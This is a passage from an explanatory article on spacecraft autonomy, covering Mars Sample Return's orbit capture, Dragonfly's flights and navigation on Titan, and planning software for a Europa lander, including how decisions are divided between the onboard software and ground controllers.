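The camera is too sensitive for close work, and by the time the orbiter is 400 metres away, the container is overexposed and out of focus. Airbus considered replacing the camera at short range with another single camera, a stereo pair or a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Kanani and colleagues explain that the lidar was the heaviest option but worked in darkness and with the Sun in view. Because it measures distance directly, the orbiter no longer needs special burns to work it out.

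The orbiter switches from camera to lidar guidance between 1 kilometre and 400 metres from the container. The lidar searches a square 5 degrees wide, locks on and starts tracking while the camera still guides the orbiter. The main computer checks that the lidar's measurements agree with its own prediction before using them. A second lidar provides a further check.

The lidar detects only the near side of the container, so the average of its measurements lies about 7 centimetres from the true centre. The software corrects for this offset. The container may be tumbling at up to 30 revolutions per minute, but because it is roughly ball-shaped, the orbiter can aim at its centre without matching its rotation.

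Within 1.2 metres, part of the container falls outside the lidar's view and the orbiter can no longer brake in time to avoid contact. It drifts for the remaining 24 to 60 seconds, depending on its speed, and thrusters no longer correct its position. Orbital motion meanwhile pushes the two objects apart sideways by approximately

sideways drift ≈ 2π × distance left × drift time / T

At a drift of 2 centimetres per second, the container moves 6 centimetres relative to the orbiter in 3 seconds, more than half the allowed error of 10 centimetres. The orbiter aims slightly to one side beforehand so that the drift brings the container into the opening. It continues to control its orientation until capture.

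### What the orbiter may decide

The design divides authority as follows:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Where to search and which orbit the container is in | Ground |
| Whether to leave a hold point or the last station | Ground |
| Safety limits and emergency responses for the next leg | Ground |
| Size, direction and timing of burns within a leg | Orbiter |
| When to stop at the next hold point | Orbiter |
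| Whether to retreat or avoid a collision | Orbiter; the ground can also order a retreat |
| How to respond to a fault within 1.2 m | Nobody |

The orbiter stays at each hold point until people on Earth approve its departure. It continues without a reply from Earth at only one step. After people approve the departure from 1 kilometre, the orbiter loops near the container while they check the first lidar measurements. Unless they object, it stops on its second pass at the 400-metre hold point, where it needs approval to go any further.

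The papers describe the start of the approach differently. Falcoz and colleagues require ground controllers to check the camera's measurements before the software may use them to navigate. In the version Kanani and colleagues describe, the main computer runs the check and the approach then begins, although people can also inspect the pictures.

The orbiter can move away from danger without permission. A second computer, with its own sensors and thrusters, monitors the main one whenever the escape manoeuvre is ready. It carries out the manoeuvre if the main computer requests it or appears to have failed. Most spacecraft have similar authority to enter safe mode, but here the safe response is to move away.

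Falcoz and colleagues call a distance of 1.2 metres from the container the point of non-return. From there, the software can no longer respond to faults, because their design disables all reconfiguration until the capture system confirms that it has the container. Switching to spare equipment at that stage would probably do more harm than good, since a stray thruster firing could knock the container away.

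### Why slow flight makes room for approval

The response-time test has different results for waiting and for steering. At a hold point, the orbiter drifts away slowly and can keep itself powered. Kanani and colleagues expect it to spend about 24 hours at the first hold point. Even a slow reply from Earth does little harm there, whereas each hour of discussion used up part of Philae's battery. Contact gaps are also tolerable. Falcoz and colleagues estimate about 70 minutes of radio coverage per two-hour revolution, and say the orbiter may have to wait half a revolution before it can send the first pictures.

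Steering cannot wait as long, even at walking pace or slower. The last 60 metres take 20 to 50 minutes, so people might have time for one exchange with the orbiter when Mars is close to Earth. But suppose the orbiter picks up a sideways speed of just 1 millimetre per second. During a 20-minute round trip it moves

0.001 m/s × 1,200 s = 1.2 m

That is twelve times the allowed error. Paul Duteis, a rendezvous engineer at ESA, rules out remote piloting because commands would be out of date before they arrived.

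This division fits the view that authority moves on board only where it has to. Airbus gave the software control of the burns because people could not make the corrections in time, and left the approvals on Earth because waiting for them did little harm. Trust still mattered, since the hold points would have let controllers see how the real spacecraft behaved at 5 kilometres before they allowed it to approach to 1 kilometre. A failure at 5 kilometres would probably have delayed the capture by a few days, whereas one in the last few metres could have damaged the capture system or sent the container into a different orbit.

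More autonomy might have saved operators some work, but it would have helped the mission little. The container could have stayed in orbit for years, and the samples inside would have been very hard to replace. If a spacecraft had to make many captures, operators might have good reason to remove some of the hold points after a few successes.

### Tests and simulated accuracy

Falcoz and colleagues simulated the complete approach, including sensor errors, fuel sloshing in the tanks and solar panel vibration. The simulated orbiter met its requirement of less than 10 centimetres of sideways error along each axis at capture. The limit is three standard deviations, so if the errors follow a normal distribution, about 99.7% of attempts should fall within it on each axis.

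Engineers tested the lidar from a van by measuring the position of a model container hung from a crane 1 to 800 metres away. Another device made the model tumble. The random error in distance was about 1 centimetre within 100 metres and 2 centimetres beyond that. The camera's early results came from simulated pictures, and Kanani and colleagues planned to generate about 30 million more by the end of 2023. They also planned to point a ground-based test camera at satellites and faint stars.

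Other planned tests would have connected the parts. Airbus would have run the flight software on a test bench with both sensors, feeding it artificial pictures and laser measurements. Engineers intended to test the last 25 metres of the approach with a real lidar and a model container at a German Aerospace Center facility, where two robots can reproduce the relative motion of two spacecraft. They could not scale down a longer approach to fit the building, because a lidar measures actual distance.

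ESA's *Europe's Earth Return Orbiter reaches design maturity* reports that the spacecraft's main platform passed its critical design review, a check of the detailed design. The simulated accuracy is good evidence that the design could work, but it depends on how well engineers modelled Mars, the container and the sensors. DART's team could correct its models with tests during the flight, but the orbiter never reached the stage of in-flight tests.

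### The end of the programme

Mars Sample Return ended because of its cost. One estimate reached $11 billion, with samples arriving in 2040. The budget that Congress passed in January 2026 gave the programme no money. The House approved the budget by 397 votes to 28 on 8 January, and the Senate by 82 to 15 a week later (Kiraly 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). It became law on 23 January (National Academies, *2026 CJS Summary and Hidden Gems*). The accompanying agreement, which David quotes, "does not support the existing Mars Sample Return (MSR) program".

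Congress provided $110 million for a budget line called Mars Future Missions, about 1% of the $11 billion estimate for Mars Sample Return. Live Science's *NASA's Mars Sample Return is dead* notes that this money can pay for some of the programme's existing work, including landing systems.

Before the vote, ESA suggested turning the orbiter into a science and relay mission called ZefERO, as European Spaceflight's *ESA to Repurpose European Service Module and Earth Return Orbiter* describes. But after ESA's council met on 18 and 19 March 2026, exploration director Daniel Neuenschwander said that member states had asked ESA to cancel the orbiter. European Spaceflight's *ESA Member States Call for Cancellation of Earth Return Orbiter* adds that ESA was discussing with Airbus how to reuse some of the technology, such as the electric engines. Airbus had received a €491 million contract for the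 orbiter in 2020.

In November 2026, NASA announced the Perseverance Sample Retrieval Architecture, a study to find another way to collect the tubes. Smith (2026), in *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*, reports that an internal team will start in January 2027 and spend a year reviewing past advice, what industry can do and different ways to carry out the mission. David (2026), in *NASA's New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed*, expects the final report in the winter of 2027–28. An earlier review found that NASA could return samples by 2035 for about $8 billion. The new team has yet to decide whether its plan will include a capture in Mars orbit.

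### Tianwen-3

China may be the first to attempt such a capture. Its Tianwen-3 mission aims to launch on two rockets around 2028 and bring back about 500 grams of material in 2031. Deng (2026) reports in *Tianwen-3 mission enters prototype phase, prioritizing search for Martian life traces* that engineers were building prototypes in September 2026. The spacecraft consists of a lander, an ascent vehicle, a service module, an orbiter and a return module. China plans to collect its own samples, some from as deep as two metres, rather than use Perseverance's tubes.

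Deng and David list these parts but do not explain how the orbiter will find the samples in orbit, which sensors it will use or where it will need approval from Earth. China has done a similar task at the Moon, where the ascent vehicles of Chang'e 5 and Chang'e 6 docked with their orbiters in 2020 and 2024. People could follow those dockings almost live. The communication delay at Mars is too long for that, so Tianwen-3 will have to steer the final metres on its own.

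## Dragonfly: flying and landing on Titan

Dragonfly is a NASA rotorcraft the size of a small car. It should reach Titan, Saturn's largest moon, in 2034 and spend more than three years flying between landing sites to study their chemistry. A rotorcraft in the air soon runs out of power, so it can't wait for approval at hold points, as the orbiter that Airbus designed for Mars could have. Aerospace America gives Dragonfly's flight time as about 30 minutes and the signal delay as up to 90 minutes each way, so the craft will be back on the ground before people on Earth learn that it has taken off.

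Dragonfly therefore has to fly and land without help from Earth. People choose where it goes next, since that decision can wait for days.

### Why the craft cannot hover and wait

Titan is an easy place to fly. The power that a rotorcraft needs to hover follows the rule

hovering power ∝ √(weight³ / (air density × rotor area))

Titan's gravity is one-seventh of Earth's and its air is 4.3 times as dense, according to Paul Marks's 2022 description of Dragonfly's design. An aircraft on Titan therefore needs about 2.6% of the power it would need on Earth ((1/7)^1.5 / √4.3).

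That is still far more than Dragonfly's nuclear generator can supply. The generator produces about 110 watts, and the craft flies on an 11.5-kilowatt-hour battery. Even if all the generator's power went into the battery, a full charge would take

11,500 watt-hours / 110 watts ≈ 105 hours

or more than four days. Hovering through a three-hour exchange with Earth would take about six full charges.

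Titan's rotation also interrupts contact. The moon turns once in about 16 Earth days, so Earth is below the horizon of a site near the equator for about eight days at a time. Dragonfly has no relay orbiter to fill the gap. From Titan, Earth always appears within about 6 degrees of the Sun, so it rises and sets within about six hours of the Sun. The contact gap therefore nearly coincides with the Titan night, when the craft hibernates and recharges.

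During the eight days when Earth is above the horizon, signals have time for about 60 round trips between Earth and Titan. In *EDL Concept of Operations for the Dragonfly Rotorcraft Mission to Titan* (EDL stands for entry, descent and landing), Wright, Vaughan and colleagues expect one flight every one or two Titan days, or 16 to 32 Earth days. In *NASA's Dragonfly Rotorcraft Lander Mission to Titan*, Barnes, Turtle and colleagues (2025) write that the craft will spend over 99% of its time on the ground, and they prefer to call it a "relocatable lander".

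### Two hours under parachutes

Dragonfly will arrive at 7.4 kilometres per second inside an aeroshell, a protective capsule with a heat shield. The entry resembles one at Mars, but Titan's atmosphere is so deep and dense that the craft will spend about two hours descending under parachutes. On the average timeline, it leaves the aeroshell 129 minutes after entering the atmosphere. That is slightly less than the shortest round trip for a signal between Earth and Saturn, so even an instant reply to a report sent at entry would arrive after the release.

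Wright and colleagues count about 350 events in this sequence, which engineers have grouped into about 30 scripted activities. Because the total descent time is uncertain by nearly 1,000 seconds, onboard measurements trigger the important steps instead of a fixed timetable. For example, the software opens the first parachute after the deceleration has passed 5 times Earth's gravity and fallen back to the level expected at 1.5 times the speed of sound. It also waits up to five seconds for the swaying capsule to point close to its direction of travel. Pressure readings later trigger the main parachute.

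The mission disables safe mode for the whole sequence. From 38 minutes before entry until landing, the craft sends only simple radio tones, each lasting about a minute and indicating a particular event or fault. The tones can help people work out what went wrong but cannot help the craft. The transmitter also has to be off during some of the most dangerous steps.

Near the end of the descent, the capsule drops its heat shield and lowers the craft by about a metre so that the rotors stick out into the air. The software then runs the rotors at different speeds to stop the capsule from spinning.

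### From release to touchdown

Wright and colleagues describe the first flight as follows:

1. When the craft measures a height of 906 metres above the ground, it slows its rotors to idle and fires the fasteners that hold it to the capsule. It needs up to 2.5 seconds to slide clear of its guide rails.
2. A craft that drops straight down falls into air that its own rotors have stirred up, which makes it hard to control. The software rolls the craft to one side to fly out of this turbulence. This transition to powered flight should take 18 to 24 seconds.
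3. The craft turns north and descends to about 110 metres. This heading takes it across the dunes instead of along them, so it should soon reach flatter ground between them.
4. It flies level and scans the surface with its lidar until it finds a safe site.
5. It turns around and uses pictures from the outward pass to find the site again.
6. It descends steeply to 20 metres, slowing to 1 metre per second, and then straight down at 0.4 metres per second.

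The flight should take 20 to 40 minutes, depending on how soon the craft finds a safe site. It must land with more than half its battery charge left, because it needs energy to set itself up on the ground.

In the last 20 metres of the descent, the rotors may blow up enough dust to blind the camera and lidar, so the software ignores both. Below 5 metres it also ignores the pressure sensors, because air pushed against the ground can distort their readings. It then relies on accelerometers and gyroscopes until it detects contact and cuts the thrust. It can no longer abort the landing at that height.

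People choose the region where Dragonfly's capsule comes down and write all the rules its software follows, but the software chooses the landing site. After touchdown, it uses an antenna to search for Earth. Once they have contact, people decide how to proceed.

Engineers chose to release Dragonfly in mid-air mainly to save mass. The craft already has to be able to fly and land, so it doesn't need a landing platform or a sky crane like those that lowered Curiosity and Perseverance on cables. Its first flight therefore comes at the most dangerous point of the mission, and it has no other way to reach the ground safely. Perseverance's operators, by contrast, could try the Onboard Planner and return to the old method if they disliked it.

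### How Dragonfly tracks its position

Titan has no navigation satellites and no useful magnetic field, and its haze hides the stars. Maps from Cassini's flybys are too coarse to guide low flight. *Preliminary Design of the Dragonfly Navigation Filter* (Schilling, McGee and colleagues, 2023) describes how the craft instead combines several imperfect measurements to navigate.

Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure Dragonfly's motion 200 times a second. Adding up the accelerations gives its speed, and adding up the speeds gives its position. But a small constant error in acceleration causes a position error that grows with the square of the time, as DART's shift did under constant thrust. The simulations use a typical accelerometer error of 40 millionths of Earth's gravity, or about 0.0004 metres per second squared. By itself, this error would put the position off by about half a metre after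 50 seconds and more than 600 metres after half an hour. The sensors are therefore good enough for the final seconds of a landing but need correcting during the rest of a flight.

The craft also has to know which way it is pointing before it takes off. To find north, it sits still for about an hour while its gyroscopes measure Titan's rotation. Titan turns by only 0.94 degrees per hour, so this takes about 16 times as long as it would on Earth. In 500 simulated cases, an hour was enough to bring the error below 1 degree (three standard deviations). Over a 3-kilometre flight, an error of 1 degree would still carry the craft 52 metres to one side.

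Dragonfly calculates its height from air pressure, which falls as the craft climbs, and uses a lidar to measure the distance to the ground directly. After one or two Titan days of weather observations, the height calculated from pressure should be accurate to within 2.5%, or 10 metres at the usual cruising height of 400 metres. On most flights the lidar points in five slightly different directions, so the software can also estimate the slope below.

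A downward-facing camera takes one picture per second to measure sideways motion. If the ground shifts by a number of pixels between two pictures, the craft has moved by

distance = height × pixel size × shift in pixels / focal length

The preliminary camera design has pixels 4.8 micrometres wide and a focal length of 5.75 millimetres. At 400 metres, one pixel covers about 0.33 metres, so a 30-pixel shift means the craft has moved about 10 metres.

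### Matching pictures of sand

The ground may have few distinct features, and the craft tilts and turns between pictures. Witte, Jenkins and colleagues (2022), in *Preliminary Flight Testing of Dragonfly's Electro-Optical Terrain Sensing Function*, explain how the software deals with both problems. It first redraws the new picture as it would look from the place where the camera took the old one. It then calculates how well the two match at every possible shift:

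match = F⁻¹( F₁F₂* / |F₁F₂*| )

Here F₁ and F₂ are the Fourier transforms of the pictures, which break each picture into wave patterns of different widths. F₂* is the complex conjugate of F₂, and F⁻¹ turns the result back into a map. Dividing by the size of the product discards the strength of each pattern and keeps only its position, so faint ripples in sand can count as much as a bright rock. The highest peak on the map marks the shift between the pictures. If the second-highest peak is more than 60% as high as the highest, the software rejects the result as ambiguous.

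The choice of reference picture matters because each comparison adds a small error. If the errors are independent, and each comparison spans a distance *D* with a typical error *e*, the error after a flight of length *L* is about

e × √(L/D)

If each comparison has an error of half a metre, a 4-kilometre flight accumulates 5 metres of error when comparisons span 40 metres, but 2.5 metres when they span 160 metres. The software therefore compares each new picture with the oldest suitable one that still overlaps it. Very long spans are less accurate over uneven terrain because the redrawing assumes flat ground.

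### Breadcrumbs

Even with good comparisons, the error keeps growing as long as the craft flies over new ground. To correct it, the craft saves pictures along the way, which the team calls breadcrumbs, each with the craft's estimated position, height and orientation. When the craft comes back, it matches a new picture with a saved one and corrects its estimated position relative to that place.

The software uses breadcrumbs from earlier in the same flight to retrace the craft's path, and breadcrumbs from previous flights to find places the craft has already visited. For landing, it uses pictures of the landing site. An error of 100 metres in the craft's estimated position on Titan doesn't matter much, as long as its position relative to the picture of the site is accurate.

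Breadcrumbs can also lead the software to underestimate its position error. Suppose the position estimate is off by 20 metres when the craft saves ten pictures in a row. All ten saved positions contain roughly the same error, so matching all ten pictures does not provide ten independent checks. The standard solution tracks how the errors in all the saved positions are related, but Schilling and colleagues found that this took too much computation for the flight computer. Their software tracks only the breadcrumbs in current use and approximates the rest.

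In simulations over terrain modelled on the Namib Desert, matching one or more pictures from an earlier flight, called breadcrumbs, cut the position error relative to those pictures to less than 5 metres.

### How the craft scores a landing site

At the search height of about 110 metres, the lidar switches from measuring a few points to scanning. It takes 120,000 measurements per second and has a field of view 15 degrees wide, so it covers a strip of ground about

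2 × 110 m × tan(7.5°) ≈ 29 m

wide. If the craft flies at 10 metres per second, the cruising speed in some of the simulations, that works out at roughly 400 measurements per square metre. The software turns them into a three-dimensional map and marks two main hazards: rocks more than 25 centimetres high and slopes steeper than 10 degrees.

A safe site must have a radius of at least 10 metres. Wright and colleagues write that the software ranks the sites by their relative probability of a safe touchdown, given the slopes and the number and size of the rocks. A simplified model shows how rocks affect the ranking. If dangerous rocks lie at random, and the craft covers an area *A* when it lands, then

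chance of missing every rock = e^(−rocks per square metre × A)

The 2022 design covered about 14 square metres of ground. With one dangerous rock per 100 square metres, the chance of landing clear of rocks is 87%, and with one per 1,000 square metres it is nearly 99%. A real landing-site score also has to account for slopes and for how accurately the craft can reach its chosen spot.

Before the craft turns back, its software checks that it has saved camera pictures showing the best site on the lidar map, because the craft will need them to find the site again.

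### One leapfrog flight

After its first landing, Dragonfly will normally land only in places it has already examined. On a scout flight, it examines a new area and returns to where it started. On a leapfrog flight, it also examines a new area, but lands at a site it scouted on an earlier flight.

Suppose Dragonfly is at site A and has already scouted site B, 3 kilometres away. The next area of interest, C, lies 3 kilometres beyond B. The flight divides the decisions as follows:

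| Step | Ground decides | Craft decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before take-off | Whether B is safe, where to scout next and when to fly | Its heading and starting position, from its own sensors |
| Climb and flight to B | The route | Rotor speeds and corrections from old breadcrumbs |
| Flight from B to C | The area to examine | Which new pictures to save |
| Scan of C | Nothing during the flight | Which places look safe enough to land |
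| Return and landing at B | The landing site, in advance | The approach and the moment of touchdown |
| After landing | Whether to use C next time | Shutdown of the flight systems |

The craft flies 6 kilometres out and 3 kilometres back. At 10 metres per second, that takes 15 minutes, plus time to climb, scan and land. It flies 9 kilometres to advance by 3, and the extra 6 kilometres allow it to scan C in advance. People can then study the pictures and lidar maps of C for days before sending the craft there.

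The old breadcrumbs are most useful on the way to B. Schilling and colleagues allow for a difference of up to about 1.7 degrees between the headings that the craft measures before two separate flights. Over 3 kilometres, that amounts to

3,000 m × tan(1.7°) ≈ 89 m

From a height of 400 metres, the camera sees an area about 800 metres wide, so the new pictures mostly overlap the old ones and the software can correct the error in the craft's estimated position. If the craft waited until it was 100 metres above the ground to compare pictures, the camera would see an area only about 200 metres wide, and finding a match would be much harder. Past B, the craft has no old pictures and the error grows again, but it shrinks as the craft returns to B.

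### Faults in mid-flight

A spacecraft in orbit can usually respond to a fault by entering safe mode, but Dragonfly has to land first. According to Aerospace America, engineers have prepared decision trees that can have the craft land immediately, hop to a new place nearby, scout for another site or return to its last one.

In January 2026, Michael Marshall, a guidance engineer at the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which is building Dragonfly, explained one part of how the craft will respond to a fault in flight. If Dragonfly has covered at least half the distance to its planned safe site, it continues. Otherwise it returns to where it took off. On a direct flight to a site 3 kilometres away, it would turn back after a fault at 1 kilometre but continue after a fault at 2 kilometres. It would never be more than 1.5 kilometres from the nearer site, a flight of two and a half minutes at 10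 metres per second.

The rule is easy to test, but distance only approximates the energy needed. With a tailwind of 1 metre per second, the craft would travel at 11 metres per second going on and 9 going back, which would move the break-even point from 50% of the way to 45%. This difference is small, and surface winds on Titan are usually light.

The craft keeps a list of five nearby places that looked safe on earlier flights, for emergencies in which neither site is suitable. It lands immediately only if a fault leaves too little time to reach any of them. People on Earth learn about the fault only after the craft lands, when it can wait for them to diagnose it.

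Spare equipment should make some of these emergencies less likely. Marks reports that Dragonfly can lose one of its eight rotors and still fly, which was the main reason for choosing eight over four. Dragonfly also carries a second set of accelerometers and gyroscopes, and the software switches to the second set if the first fails.

On the first flight the craft has no take-off site to return to and no list of places it has already seen. If it finds nothing safe, it can only keep searching until the battery runs low. The landing region is therefore especially important, and the mission team is aiming for ground it expects to be fairly flat and smooth.

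### Desert flights and their errors

No place on Earth reproduces Titan's cold, dense air and weak gravity together, so engineers test each part separately. In May 2022, the team flew a half-scale craft over the Imperial Sand Dunes in California to test navigation. Witte and colleagues give these results for the last day:

| Flight | Distance | Landing error |
|---|---|---|
| Medium scout | 1.2 km | 2.1 m |
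| Medium leapfrog | 1.4 km | 2.2 m |
| Long leapfrog | 1.7 km | 11.8 m |
| Long scout | 2.5 km | 6.0 m |
| Long loop, with a commercial autopilot | 2.4 km | 0.8 m |

Dragonfly's own software controlled the first four flights, with an average error of 5.5 metres. Three of the four landed well within the 10-metre radius of the smallest site Dragonfly may use. The other, the long leapfrog, missed by more than 10 metres, and on Titan such an error could put the craft among rocks.

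There are good reasons to expect better results on Titan. The team later found that it had calibrated the test camera badly and that the camera pointed about 1.4 degrees away from its assumed direction. Correcting both errors in a replay of the flights cut the main sideways bias in the breadcrumb measurements from about 27 pixels to less than 1. The test craft also had a simpler laser that could not measure slopes. But the test flights lasted about 10 minutes at a height of 100 metres, while Dragonfly will fly for up to half an hour, usually at 400 metres.

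The tests also revealed problems that simulations had missed or underestimated. Around midday, the craft's shadow stayed in the same part of every picture while the sand moved past, and the software sometimes matched the shadow instead of the ground. Titan's light is too diffuse to cast such a shadow. A problem at dusk was more relevant, because the dim light and plain sand resembled conditions Dragonfly may encounter. In those pictures, faint patterns produced by the camera spoiled some matches. Subtracting these patterns fixed the matches in a replay, and the team added this step to the design.

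### Progress towards launch

Other tests have covered the flight hardware. Gizmodo's *NASA Plans to Visit a Toxic Moon* (2023) reports more than 700 wind-tunnel runs with a half-scale model, including tests of the transition to powered flight. Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University found that the upper and lower rotors disturbed each other's airflow, and NASA changed their alignment in 2023. Engineers dropped a full-scale parachute over Arizona on 11 February 2026, according to NASA's *Dragonfly's parachute passes the test*.

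Engineers began testing the assembled systems together the same month. They hung the craft just above the floor for a few hours to put flight-like loads on its structure (Johns Hopkins APL, *Dragonfly clears key tests as assembly comes together*, 2026). They also pressurised its outer shell to check for leaks, since Titan's air pressure is about 1.5 times Earth's.

On 23 October, NASA (2026) announced in *NASA's Dragonfly Completes First Simulated Flight* that the craft had flown a simulated mission. The scenario began after separation from the capsule, with Dragonfly crossing the dunes and scanning the ground. Such a test can show whether the flight computers and software work together as planned, but not whether engineers have modelled Titan's air or the rotors' behaviour correctly.

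The seven-camera package was the first of Dragonfly's science instruments to arrive for installation, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *NASA's Titan-Bound Dragonfly Rotorcraft Gets Its Eyes* (2026). Jspace News' *Dragonfly's seven science cameras installed for Titan* (2026) reports that all seven were in place by mid-November. The launch period opens on 5 July 2028.

### What Ingenuity proved

Ingenuity, the only rotorcraft to have flown on another world, made 72 flights on Mars. Its longest flights lasted less than three minutes, too short for a signal to travel to Earth and back, so people could not steer it from Earth either. It measured its motion with accelerometers, gyroscopes, a laser altimeter and a downward-facing camera, much as Dragonfly will.

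Ingenuity differed from Dragonfly mainly in that people could inspect its landing sites in advance. Pictures from the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter show details about 30 centimetres across, and Perseverance photographed some of the sites from the ground. The team used these pictures to certify landing areas before sending the helicopter there. Ingenuity could avoid some hazards on its own only after a software update in late 2022, a year and a half after it began flying. Cassini's radar maps of Titan show nothing smaller than a few hundred metres, so Dragonfly has to make its own detailed maps from the air.

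Ingenuity's last flight, on 18 January 2024, shows a risk for Dragonfly, which will also fly over sand. New Space Economy (2026) reports that the helicopter lost track of its position over plain, sandy ground, landed hard and broke its rotor blades. Dragonfly's method should work better over such ground because it compares large parts of each picture instead of following individual features. The dusk flight in California provides some, but weak, evidence for this because it was a single good landing with a different autopilot.

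Much of Dragonfly's arrival and navigation has a flight record:

| Function | Earlier use | What is new for Dragonfly |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and parachute descent at Titan | Huygens probe, 2005 | A much larger capsule and different parachutes |
| Speed from successive pictures | Landings of Spirit and Opportunity; Ingenuity | Flights of several kilometres over unmapped ground |
| Hazard detection with lidar | Chang'e 3 at the Moon, 2013 | A search in forward flight, then a return to the site |
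| Breadcrumb navigation | Tests on Earth | First use on another world |
| Transition from free fall to rotor flight | Wind-tunnel tests and simulations | First use on another world |

The transition to powered flight looks like the riskiest step. It lasts less than half a minute, depends on turbulent air that is hard to model, and has to work on the first attempt. A failure in breadcrumb navigation would also be serious, but the team could start with short trips on later flights and study how well the matching worked.

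Dragonfly will have the most authority on its first flight, before its software has ever been used on Titan. It has to choose a landing site in a place nobody has seen in detail, because people cannot do it in time. After that landing, people will make most of the decisions about where it lands. Witte and colleagues do not expect the mission to use loop flights, which end at a new place without scouting it first, even though a successful arrival would show that the craft can choose a site by itself. Scouting uses extra energy, but the weeks between flights give people time to examine a site first.

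## Landers for Europa and Enceladus

A lander on Jupiter's moon Europa would have about 30 days in total, whereas Dragonfly can wait on the ground for weeks because its generator recharges the battery. JPL's Europa Lander concept called for a spacecraft to dig into the ice, test samples for signs of life and send home the results before its battery ran out. From 2019 to 2022, JPL engineers built prototype software that could run most of this work by itself. It would have made decisions that Philae's team made on Earth, such as whether to dig somewhere new or spend the remaining energy on sending data.

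### One exchange before digging

Europa probably has a salty ocean under its frozen crust, and traces of any life there could reach the surface. Radiation around Jupiter damages complex molecules in the top layer of ice, so the lander would have to dig down at least 10 centimetres. Wagner, Mauceri and colleagues, in *Demonstrating Autonomy for Complex Space Missions*, list four conditions that make this harder than similar work on Mars:

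- The battery cannot be recharged, and the lander would last 20 to 30 days.
- A signal takes about 45 minutes to reach Earth.
- Earth is out of sight for 42 of every 84 hours, the length of a day on Europa.
- Nobody knows what the surface is like at the scale of a lander. NASA's Europa Clipper probe, due to arrive in 2030, will probably not show enough detail to plan the digging.

Thirty days is less than nine Europan days and includes about 360 hours of possible contact. Within each 42-hour contact period, the time people need to make decisions would be a bigger problem than the light-time delay. Signals could make 28 round trips in that period, but if each decision took seven hours, as a planning cycle for Curiosity did by 2020, an exchange would last at least eight and a half hours. Four exchanges would take at least 34 hours, not including the time the lander needs to warm its arm and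 dig.

Under the mission timeline, the lander would choose a site and excavate it on the first Europan day after landing. Wagner and colleagues conclude that this leaves time for only one exchange with Earth before the digging is done. The team running Phoenix, a lander that dug into Martian ice in 2008, used several exchanges to compare possible sites. On Europa, a question that came up just as Earth set would delay the lander by 42 hours, or nearly 6% of a 30-day mission. Wagner and colleagues therefore want the lander to make the choices and people to check them.

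### From goals to a plan

JPL tested two programs for running the mission. One was MEXEC, an onboard planner first developed for Europa Clipper. *A Utility-Driven Approach to Onboard Scheduling and Execution* (Russino, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains how MEXEC breaks large tasks into smaller ones. "Sample site 1", for example, becomes a chain of commands to heat the arm, dig, find a target, collect the sample, move it to the instruments, analyse it and transmit the results. A chain can have several versions, so the lander can skip digging if it has already dug at the site, and it can send either full or compressed data.

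Engineers give each chain a utility, a number for its scientific value. A chain yields nearly all of this value only when its data reach Earth. A sample full of microbes would have almost no value if the battery died before the lander could send the results.

The planner then searches for the most valuable set of chains that the battery can support:

1. It starts with an empty plan.
2. It tries adding a complete chain, and rejects the result if the energy runs out or a necessary condition is missing.
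3. It ranks the possible next steps by the value of the plan so far plus the new chain's value per unit of energy.
4. After examining a set number of options, it chooses the plan with the highest total value. If two plans tie, it picks the one that uses less energy.

Suppose the battery has 100 units of energy left. A sample with full data uses 60 units and is worth 10 points, while a sample with compressed data uses 45 units and is worth 8. The lander has enough energy for one sample with full data, for 10 points, or two with compressed data, for 16. The planner would choose the second option, even though scientists would learn less from each sample.

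Flexible execution handles small surprises while the plan is running. If a task overruns, the software delays the next one, and if a task fails, the software can retry it immediately. This takes little computing because the software does not search for a new plan. For larger surprises, the planner starts a new search using the measured battery charge and the data the lander has collected about the ice. Perseverance's planner also reschedules, but it does not look for more valuable targets.

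### Ranked scores

Simply adding up the scores for each task can produce plans that scientists would strongly dislike. Suppose analysing a sample scores 0.2 and each of ten earthquake recordings scores 0.9. The recordings total 9, so the lander might never dig for a sample.

The full prototype avoids this by ranking the scores. From highest to lowest, the ranks are:

1. Mission rules
2. Analysis of the sample
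3. Pictures after collection
4. Pictures before collection
5. Pictures after digging
6. Pictures before digging
7. A default score for tasks with no direct scientific result

The planner adds up each plan's scores separately at each rank. It compares two plans at the highest rank and moves to the next rank only if they tie. Because sampling ranks above recording earthquakes, a plan with one sample beats a plan with no samples and any number of earthquake recordings.

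Strict ranks limit what the lander may decide. People choose which goals matter most, and the software decides how to achieve them. Operators can see which score led the software to choose a plan. But the method can waste energy, because the lander will pursue a sample that has almost no chance of containing anything interesting. Wagner and colleagues accept that a planner without strict ranks might return more science, but they chose ranks so that the lander would follow its operators' priorities.

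### When to leave a site

The lander would also have to judge whether each sample showed signs of life, because the result would affect where it dug next. Software would score data from a microscope and two chemical instruments, then turn the scores into yes-or-no answers for several kinds of evidence, such as cell-like structures or a pattern of molecules that suggests life. Only certain combinations of answers would count as positive. People on Earth could examine the data later and override the result.

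The basic rules for moving were simple. The lander would start at the most promising site, take no more than three samples there, and leave after the first negative one. Suppose it can reach three sites, A, B and C, each with three targets:

| Sample | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Positive | Stay at A |
| A2 | Negative | Move to B |
| B1 | Negative | Move to C |
| C1 | Positive | Stay at C |
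| C2 | Positive | Stay at C |
| C3 | Positive | Site finished; return to the unused targets |

If energy remains, the lander can go back for A3, B2 and B3.

The rule keeps the lander from spending its limited time on barren ice, but a single negative result can make it leave a good site. If a site contains signs of life and the instruments detect them 80% of the time, the chance of three positive results in a row is 0.8³, or 51%. In the other 49% of cases, the lander would leave early and spend energy digging at another site. It could correct some of these mistakes by returning to the unused targets, if the battery lasted.

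### Four ways to handle a failure

*Analyzing the Efficacy of Flexible Execution, Replanning, and Plan Optimization* (Wang, Russino and colleagues, 2022) compares four strategies in a simplified simulation. With a static plan, the lander stops at the first failed task. With ground recovery, it waits for people to fix each failure. In the third strategy, the lander tries flexible execution first and contacts the ground if that does not work. In the fourth, it also tries replanning before contacting the ground.

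The simulation did not estimate how often tasks would fail on Europa or how often a repair would work. Wang and colleagues assumed that each task had a 10% chance of failure, that flexible execution could fix 30% of failures, and that replanning could fix 60% of the rest. People could always fix whatever remained. For 100 tasks, these assumptions give:

| Strategy | Failures fixed on board | Waits for the ground |
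|---|---|---|
| Static plan | 0 | 0; the plan ends at the first failure |
| Ground recovery | 0 | 10 |
| Flexible execution | 3 | 7 |
| Flexible execution and replanning | 7.2 | 2.8 |

A static plan completes an average of nine tasks before its first failure:

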